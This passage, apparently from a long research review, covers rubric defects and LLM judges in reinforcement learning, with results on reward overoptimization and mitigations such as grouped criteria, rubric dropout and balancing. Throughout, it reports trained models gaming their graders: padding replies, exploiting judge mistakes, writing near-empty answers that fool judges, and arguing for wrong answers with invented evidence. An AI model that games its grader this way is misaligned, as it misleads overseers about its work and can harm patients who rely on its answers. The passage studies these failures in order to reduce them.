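| Subjective | One criterion | Uses a vague term, such as "appropriate", without explaining it |
| Non-atomic | One criterion | Combines several requirements that a judge could grade separately |
| Ungrounded | One criterion | Asks the judge to check a fact without supplying the fact or a source |
| Misaligned or rigid | One criterion | Grades the wrong thing, or demands something the question didn't ask for |
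| Missing criteria | Whole rubric | Omits a requirement that the question implies |
| Hackable | Whole rubric | Lets an answer earn a high score without being much better |
| Low signal | Whole rubric | Gives good and bad answers nearly the same score |
| Redundant | Whole rubric | Counts the same requirement more than once |

In a check of all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 labeled 65.4% misaligned or rigid and 29.6% non-atomic. It also found that 97.7% of the rubrics lacked a criterion that the conversation called for.

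Other judges gave very different figures. Across five judges, the share of rubrics flagged as hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%, and the share flagged as low signal ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%. The judges also disagreed about which items had each defect, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30. They agreed much more when they used the rubrics to grade answers, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.88. When a defect counted only if a majority of the five judges flagged it, the share of non-atomic criteria fell to 11.3%, but the share of misaligned or rigid ones was still 55.9%.

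Even the majority may find too many defects. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, took 60 expert-written rubrics for GDPval tasks and for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and added a known defect to copies of each. Claude Opus 4.8 named the right defect, or correctly reported none, 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The originals may have had unnoticed defects, but a judge that finds fault with about four in five expert rubrics is a poor guide to how common defects are.

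A statistical classifier that used 17 measurements of each rubric identified the inserted defect 75% of the time. It had an advantage over the judge because it could compare the damaged rubric with the original. A developer with a single rubric of unknown quality can't make that comparison.

Aich and colleagues also added a ninth defect, weights that don't match the importance of the criteria. In 10 of 48 expert rubrics, the criteria that a panel considered less essential tended to carry more points. The doctor's fever rubric has this defect, since its minor items together outweigh the instruction to call 111. However, a language model played the experts on the panel, so real experts need to check the panel's ranking.

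### Splitting criteria and grading again

A defect in a rubric may not change scores. Dixit and Hosseini tested whether one of the eight defects, non-atomic criteria, does. In their method, split-and-regrade, they split a combined criterion into its parts, divide its points equally among them, and have the same judge grade the same answers again.

Suppose a fever rubric gives nine points for naming at least one of three warning signs: a stiff neck, difficulty breathing or a rash that doesn't fade. A reply that names only the stiff neck earns all nine points, but it earns three if the criterion is split into a separate three-point criterion for each sign. If the original criterion instead requires all three signs, the same reply earns nothing before the split and three points after it. Splitting "at least one of" criteria should therefore lower scores, and splitting "all of" criteria should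 raise them. If the judge had just become stricter between the two gradings, both kinds of score would have fallen.

The scores in HealthBench Professional changed as predicted. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered the average score on conversations that had them by 8.4 points out of 100 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both wrote and graded the replies. When GPT-5.4 graded the same replies, the drop was 15.9 points. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points on the conversations that had them. The effect on the whole test was smaller because many conversations have neither type of criterion.

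Dixit and Hosseini compared six models with two judges and found that splitting every combined criterion lowered the models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points but didn't change their order. When they added a seventh model, which had answered fewer conversations, two models only 0.3 points apart swapped places under one judge. Developers can therefore ignore this defect when ranking models that differ clearly, but not when they require a fixed score for release, say 50, because how the requirements are grouped could decide whether a model passes.

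In the other two tests, the effect of splitting depended on the rubric. In LiveMedBench, splitting changed average scores by less than one point. In MentalHealthBench, a set of conversations about mental health, it raised most models' scores, because more than half of the "at least one of" criteria were penalties. If a rubric deducts ten points for recommending either aspirin or ibuprofen, a reply that recommends only ibuprofen loses ten points before the split and five after it.

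That example also shows why splitting isn't always an improvement. A physician might reasonably want the full deduction for either drug, just as one well-chosen warning sign might be enough for a worried parent. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that only clinicians can decide which version reflects the quality of an answer. Their experiment shows that how requirements are grouped affects scores, but it doesn't show that the original grouping was wrong. They didn't test whether the other seven defects affect scores.

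### Whether a model would find the weakness

Researchers chose the change in all these experiments, so the results can show that a grader has a weakness, but not that a model would learn to exploit it in training. Training can reward a kind of answer only after the model has written one. A model's replies already vary in length and formatting, so a judge that gives higher scores to bullet points will have plenty to reward from the first round. By contrast, the text that won on AlpacaEval was designed for that judge, and a model that gives health advice might write millions of replies without producing anything similar. Near-empty answers did appear in training, unlikely as they might seem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that the researchers first noticed the problem when a model in one of their own training runs began to write them.

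If inserting a wrong dose into a medical answer leaves its score unchanged, training on that score neither encourages nor discourages wrong doses. The risk is greater when a criterion gives points for naming a dose without stating which dose is correct, because training then rewards the model for including even a wrong dose.

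## Experiments that train a model against a grader

Only a training run can show whether a model will exploit a grader's weakness. Researchers usually train a model on one grader's scores and save a copy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. A second grader, not used in training, then scores answers from each checkpoint. This second grader should be more accurate than the first and make different mistakes. If both scores rise, the answers have probably improved. If the first score keeps rising while the second levels off or falls, the model is probably gaming the first grader.

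### A large model in place of people

Collecting enough human grades for every checkpoint is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality of each answer. The researchers had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels.

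The team then optimised answers for a proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. With both methods the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Two curves fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

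Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 would lower the gain to 1.16. Gao and colleagues picked the best-of-n formula using results with at most 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000 and found that it still fit.

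If the proxies' errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would never have fallen. The team attributes the fall to optimisation producing answers unlike those the proxies were trained on, which the proxies scored less accurately. Optimising against larger proxies gave a smaller $\beta$ and better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

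More data helps slowly after that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a much larger gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

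Neither study can detect faults in the gold model. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxies learn to do the same, and the experiment counts longer answers as an improvement.

### People as the second grader

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check the models' answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained on human judgements, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The team chose this reward because people in a pilot study had usually tried only two or three simple tests of their own.

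Readers then had three minutes to judge an argument, and programming students had ten minutes to judge a program. Neither group knew whether the work came from the original model or the trained one.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
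| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy. But the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers, and readers found its invented evidence more convincing. The trained models' programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a participant wrote but failed the full set. With the task-specific reward, readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

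These results are in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, which may explain much of the effect. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. Wen defends the setup as realistic, according to a comment on the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*.

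The table is weak evidence about ordinary training until someone reruns the other experiments with corrected code. The study still gives a good reason not to rely on quick human checks, because a developer who reads a few answers after training has the same limits as the participants and usually less time.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues applied the two-grader design to rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, the model-written collection. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run, in another.

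The second grader was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three leading models from different companies. On replies from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority verdict 82.9% of the time in medicine and 75.8% in science. GPT-OSS-120B matched it 92.1% of the time in both fields.

Every 25 rounds of training, the panel graded the model's replies to 300 test prompts per subject. The panel used the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, so any gap between their scores comes from how they applied the rubrics.

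To measure gaming, the team looked at criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose a fever reply newly earns credit for the doctor's criteria on three warning signs (8 points), fluids (4) and using a thermometer (3), but names only two signs. If the whole panel rejects the first criterion and accepts the others, the rate is 8/15, or 53%. If even one panel member accepted the two signs as enough, the rate would be zero. The rate is a cautious estimate because it counts only criteria that every panel member rejects.

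| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising until near the end of the medical run. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by round 250, then fell to 0.36 by round 450. The medical exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

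However, the rate can rise without any new gaming. Suppose a model has stopped changing and meets 30 of 100 equally weighted criteria, and the judge makes random mistakes on 5% of criteria at each checkpoint while the panel makes none. Compared with the previous checkpoint, the judge will newly credit about 3.3 criteria by mistake and 1.4 correctly, which gives a rate of 70%. Part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini may therefore be due only to slower real improvement. The rate under GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed between 15% and 28%, may be due to ordinary error. The gap between the training score and the panel's score is better evidence of gaming, because a constant rate of random mistakes would not keep raising the training score while the panel's score fell.

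On HealthBench, used as an outside check, the original model scored 0.214. Training against the weak judge raised its score to a peak of 0.293 in round 200, but by round 450 it had fallen to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's text gives a quarter, which doesn't match its scores.) Training against the strong judge raised the score to 0.319, and it stayed close to that level.

The team also compared the graders with medical and science experts, using answers from older GPT-4 models:

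| Grader | Macro-F1, medicine | Macro-F1, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.763 | 0.745 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| Panel members | 0.797 to 0.809 | 0.794 to 0.813 |

By this measure the strong training judge was about as good as the panel, so when the two disagreed, the panel may sometimes have been wrong. Agreement studies may also reveal little about how well a judge works in training. In the table, GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.04 to 0.06 below GPT-OSS-120B, yet training against it went much worse.

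Each setting had only one training run, so chance could explain some of the difference between the judges. The weak judge's failure is less likely to be due to chance, because it occurred in both subjects and with all three model sizes.

A strong judge may also fail if a model trains against it for long enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, can learn patterns that fool GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 this way. Other researchers are studying which weaknesses a model will find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge and studies how they lead to gaming. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which published tricks a model adopts when it trains against a particular judge, so that developers can screen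 judges beforehand.

### What the judges credited by mistake

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described why each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into the three groups from the first section.

One criterion in the data requires a reply to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The replies below are invented, but each would fail that criterion in a different way:

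| Judge's mistake | Share of cases | Reply that a judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
| Credits a claim that the reply only implies | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy because the body makes so much extra plasma." |
| Accepts the right topic or a related claim | 29.4% | "Blood volume changes a great deal during pregnancy." |

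GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B. The mix of types hardly varied across judges, subjects or the course of training, so the trained models seem to have exploited the same kinds of mistake more often rather than finding new ones. Mahmoud and colleagues think the mix reflects basic limits of grading with rubrics. They may be right, but the same two models described and sorted every case, and those models' tendencies could explain some of the similarity.

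### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

In the medical run with the strong judge, the training judge's scores and the panel's rose together, which suggested that the model had improved. The team then compared the final model's replies with the original's on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Both comparisons produced a winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

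Without the rubric, the judges rated both sets of replies from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average reply had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. A better judge would not have prevented this, because the problem was mainly the grading standard, but better judging did reduce the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 1 point under the strong judge and 2.26 under the weak one, and in science by 0.31 and 1.65.

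Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward adding material much more than they penalise mistakes. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria. Those that reward a reply for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, made up 90.2% of the weight, while those that require a reply to be correct or to avoid something made up 8.6%. The share of inclusion criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

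This imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer can go wrong. In the doctor's fever rubric, the penalty for aspirin is the only criterion that covers an error.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The team compared replies to the same prompts across checkpoints, because hard prompts tend to produce both fewer met criteria and more errors. Replies that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). The longer replies may therefore have contained more errors because they made more claims. To establish the cause, researchers would need to change the balance of the rubrics and train again.

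The prompt for the judges without a rubric still told them to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply. They also had to rate conciseness before giving an overall mark. Many patients would also want accurate, concise replies, but these instructions probably made the reversal larger. No doctor or patient compared the replies.

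The reversal was smaller on HealthBench. In the 718 conversations where both comparisons produced a winner, the trained model won 68% under the rubric, while the original won 57% in the rubric-free comparison. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to criteria for correctness or avoiding something, so the smaller reversal fits the team's explanation, though the two sets of rubrics also differ in other ways, including who wrote them. The result weakens HealthBench as an outside check, because the strong-judge run scored higher on it while the average rubric-free rating of its replies fell.

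### A warning from the model's own probabilities

A panel of three leading models is expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no outside grader. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the model's instructions and had the model write ten replies to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable those replies were with the rubric in the instructions and how probable they were without it:

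$$\Delta = \text{average log-probability without the rubric} - \text{average log-probability with it}$$

Both averages are per token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. If the average is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3, and the rubric makes a typical token about 35% more probable. As the gap approaches zero, the model's ordinary replies become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric.

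Those replies are a useful target because they score well even before training. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical rubric, while no checkpoint in the weak-judge run scored above 0.38 without it.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then levelled off or widened, while the training score kept rising. The gap and the panel's score always reached their best points within 100 rounds of each other, so a developer who watched the gap would have known roughly when to stop training.

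The gap measures how far a model has absorbed the rubric, whatever the rubric contains, so it can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the final checkpoint, but when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model's replies to that checkpoint's.

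## Experiments on grading standards that are harder to game

Training against a stronger judge reduces grader error, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that the model's replies could still get worse while its score rose. Other researchers have instead tried changing the grading standard by combining the verdicts differently, hiding or rebalancing criteria, adding new ones during training, or requiring the judge to quote evidence. Most of these experiments used small open models and RubricHub's model-written rubrics, so the results may not carry over to large models or to rubrics written by experts.

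### What a weighted sum does to medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, provides the fullest evidence on aggregation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with the usual weighted sum as the reward, then scored its replies to HealthBench conversations in two ways. Rubric coverage is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on the held-out consensus criteria, which assess whether a reply gets the main decision right for the user.

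Over three runs, training raised average coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 points out of 100 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average reply grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one reply to a patient who needed an ambulance, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The appropriateness score of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

No clinician graded these replies, and the size of the fall depends on which model did:

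| Judge of appropriateness | Untrained model | Trained on a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |

The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with each other (a balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). The trained model's scores fell by far the least under Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the judge used in training, so a developer who checked the model with such a closely related judge would have missed most of the fall.

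### Criteria that count only together

A small example shows what changes when criteria count only as a group. A parent writes that her baby has a fever and is struggling to breathe. The rubric has three criteria on urgency and three on home care, all worth the same:

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to seek emergency care now | Met | Not met |
| Explains that difficulty breathing is a danger sign | Met | Met |
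| Names other danger signs, such as a stiff neck | Met | Met |
| Advises plenty of fluids | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | Not met | Met |
| Warns against aspirin | Not met | Met |

The sum gives A 0.50 and B 0.83, although only A includes the advice to take the baby to hospital. Suppose instead that the three urgency criteria form one group and the three home care criteria another, and that a group earns points only if the reply meets every criterion in it. A completes the first group and B the second, so each scores 0.50.

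Grouping removes B's lead, but A scores higher only if urgency also carries more weight. If each urgency criterion counts double, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.33 with grouping. Without grouping, B still leads under the same weights, by 0.78 to 0.67.

In general, the grouped score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, ignoring minus signs, and $q_i$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $i$ (or, for a penalty, avoids the fault) and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only when every $q_i$ in the group is 1.

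Grouping the criteria changes how much each addition raises a reply's score. Under the equally weighted sum, meeting any additional criterion adds 0.17. Under grouping, telling the parent to seek emergency care would add 0.50 to B's score, while advice on fluids would add nothing to A's until the reply also covered thermometers and aspirin.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests ProRubric, a method that builds such groups automatically. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

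One of the training questions comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Points |
|---|---|
| Recognises the emergency | 59 |
| Explains the possible causes | 118 |
| Describes the examination and tests to expect | 36 |
| Communicates clearly | 20 |

Each group is worth the sum of its criteria's points, so a topic with many criteria still gets a large share of the total. A reply that never told the patient to get urgent care could earn 174 of the 233 points. The failure clauses can also be too strict. A reply fails the emergency group if it doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking, even if it sends the patient straight to hospital.

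### How much grouping recovered

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward. All the scores below come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
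| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

ProRubric did better than the weighted sum on both measures, but it recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the sum had lost. Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 points. The failure clauses added about two points, which is within the variation between runs.

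The results show that rewarding each criterion separately caused part of the harm, since the sum of separate marks, the single overall mark for the whole rubric and the groups with original wording all used the same criteria. All-or-nothing groups may not be the best design, though, because the overall mark did as well as ProRubric in medicine and needs no groups.

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed a similar reversal on rubrics that reward answers for what they include and rarely penalise mistakes. Both explanations can be partly right. About two thirds of the loss remained after grouping, and ProRubric still adds the groups' points together, so a model can gain by writing more. When judges compared replies without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's model to the untrained one in 67% of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

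The controls weaken several other explanations. Halving the length limit made replies 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. Length still matters, since those replies were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, but it can't explain why the overall mark gave better results with longer replies. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help. In the six-criterion example, doing so for the instruction to seek emergency care would only leave A and B tied at 0.63.

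A penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour did help:

| Reward and penalty | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, moderate penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| ProRubric, moderate penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| ProRubric, strong penalty | 53.6 | 28.4 |

With the weighted sum, the penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the gain in coverage. With ProRubric, a moderate penalty kept nearly half the gain in coverage and lost only six points of appropriateness. A developer who cares about both measures might prefer this combination to ProRubric alone.

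The best appropriateness score came from a simpler method that uses the rubric to choose training examples instead of as a reward. RubricHub includes answers that were each the highest-scoring of six under the rubric. A model trained to imitate them reached 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on coverage. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that light selection does less damage than heavy optimisation. But imitation lowered the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric lowered it by only 0.1.

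### Subjects where the sum did less harm

The same team also trained models on science, dialogue and writing. To compare the subjects, DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded replies to 200 prompts in each on four general criteria. These asked whether a reply answered the main request first, suited the user's situation, left out unhelpful or repeated material and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change from the untrained model:

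| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Only writing improved under the weighted sum. Two judges that compared the stories and essays without a rubric also strongly preferred those by the trained model. The researchers don't know why writing improved. Padding may do less harm in a story than in urgent medical advice, or the model may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

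In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model's replies overall, even though those replies scored lower on the four criteria. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the trained model's answers, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90% of the pairs with a clear winner. The trained model's science answers covered more but were less focused, so whether they were worse depends on what the reader wants.

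Grouping also works less well when readers want a complete list. On ResearchQA, which grades answers to research questions on how much they cover, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum 62.9. In science, an overall mark and groups with the original wording helped little. Only ProRubric's rewritten groups helped much, possibly because the judge does poorly when it has to check several technical derivations at once.

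### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the criteria and the way their scores are summed, but left a random part of each rubric out of the score in every round of training. All the replies to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra grading.

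Suppose one reply beats the others by meeting a ten-point criterion they miss, and a second beats them by meeting ten one-point criteria they miss. If each criterion has an even chance of being hidden in each round, both replies lead by five points on average. But the first loses its whole lead half the time, and the second about once in a thousand rounds. Training should therefore reward broad improvement more steadily than a single trick. Yang and colleagues offer this argument only as intuition.

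If the ten-point criterion is the instruction to call 111, hiding it makes the reward for the most important advice unreliable. The researchers suggest exempting essential criteria from being hidden, but did not test this.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to check replies to new questions. The table gives Claude's average scores late in training, between rounds 400 and 600:

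| Model and subject | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Hiding 60% of the criteria in the 8B medical run lowered the score to 27.7, probably because the remaining criteria no longer described a good answer.

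The researchers ran most settings only once. They repeated the 4B medical model with half the criteria hidden, and the two runs scored 23.1 and 26.2. That three-point difference is as large as any of the medical gains in the table, so those gains could be due to chance. The larger gains in science are more convincing.

Dropout also slowed the decline without preventing it. In science, the 8B model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the rubric hidden. The peaks were close, at 67.5 and 69.8, and both were far above the averages late in training. A developer who could afford the stronger judge would gain more by saving the best checkpoint than by hiding criteria and training to the end.

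Many rubrics state the same requirement several times. If three criteria overlap and each has an even chance of being hidden, all three are hidden in only one round out of eight. In the other rounds, at least one still rewards the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues therefore tried hiding similar criteria together, and scores rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of model and subject. The 2.8-point gain, for the 4B medical model, is based on only the later run of each method. It falls to 0.85 points when both runs are averaged.

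### Balancing kinds of criteria

Training can raise a model's total rubric score while making its answers worse in one respect. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) sorts the criteria in RubricHub's chat rubrics into five kinds: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As training raised the total, scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily. The model gained points by listing redundant or irrelevant material, and the lower conciseness scores had little effect on the total because the kinds of criteria that were improving carried much more weight.

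Their remedy is to compare replies separately on each kind of criterion. For every prompt, the training program takes a reply's score on one kind, subtracts the average for all replies to that prompt and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the results across kinds, giving each the same weight. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria on home care and two on conciseness. One reply meets all eight home care criteria but neither conciseness criterion, while another meets four on home care and both on conciseness. With the sum, the first reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6. After balancing, they tie because each does better on one kind and both kinds count equally.

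Xia and colleagues compared this directly with dropout on Qwen3-4B. The scores of trained models are averages over rounds 400 to 600:

| Test | Untrained | Weighted sum | Better dropout setting | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science exam) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

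Balancing helped most in chat and science, where the weights were most uneven. The nine-point gain on GPQA Diamond is uncertain because the test has only 198 questions. When the ProRubric team compared two rewards on it, the difference ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 points across runs. Xia and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between runs.

Dividing by the standard deviation was essential. When the researchers averaged the five kinds' raw scores instead, the chat result fell to 64.8, below the weighted sum, because the kinds whose scores varied most dominated the reward. Yang and colleagues also got a lower score than the plain sum when they gave more weight to criteria on which replies differ. Their method scored 27.0 in medicine, against 28.2 for the plain sum, but each was run only once, so the difference could be noise.

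Balancing also involves a value judgement. Giving every kind of criterion equal weight makes style count as much as safety, and few doctors would accept that in an answer about a baby who is struggling to breathe.

Rebalancing cannot reward a quality that the rubric omits, so Xia and colleagues added the part of a reward model's score that the rubric scores did not predict. This raised the Arena-Hard result to 79.6, but the reward model alone reached 77.1, almost ten points more than the rubric alone. Arena-Hard compares whole answers, which favours a reward model trained on such comparisons. The team tested the combination only in chat.

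### Revising the rubric during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds grading criteria during training. The method compares the current model's replies with those of a reference model and turns the differences into new criteria. These often concerned transparency, practicality, organisation and reasoning. If a model started to recommend ibuprofen for six-week-olds, such a comparison could reveal that the fever rubric has no criterion against it.

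The reported gain over fixed rubrics is at most 8% across public tests and the researchers' own expert-written rubrics, so the typical gain is smaller. The method also depends on whoever compares the replies, because a language model without the knowledge that ibuprofen is unsafe at that age won't write a criterion against it.

*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to a research assistant that searches the web and writes long answers. A fixed rubric suits this work poorly because the facts a good answer should contain depend partly on what the search finds. The assistant's instructions require it to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence and never to invent a source.

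Shan and Shao warn that revising the rubric and the model together can create feedback loops, shift the criteria away from their original purpose and make the result depend heavily on the evaluator. For example, if the model that writes the new criteria is biased toward long introductions, it may add a criterion that rewards them, and later replies will then seem to confirm that bias. A fixed set of held-out criteria would give the developer a stable measure while the training rubric changes.

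### Answers that claim to comply

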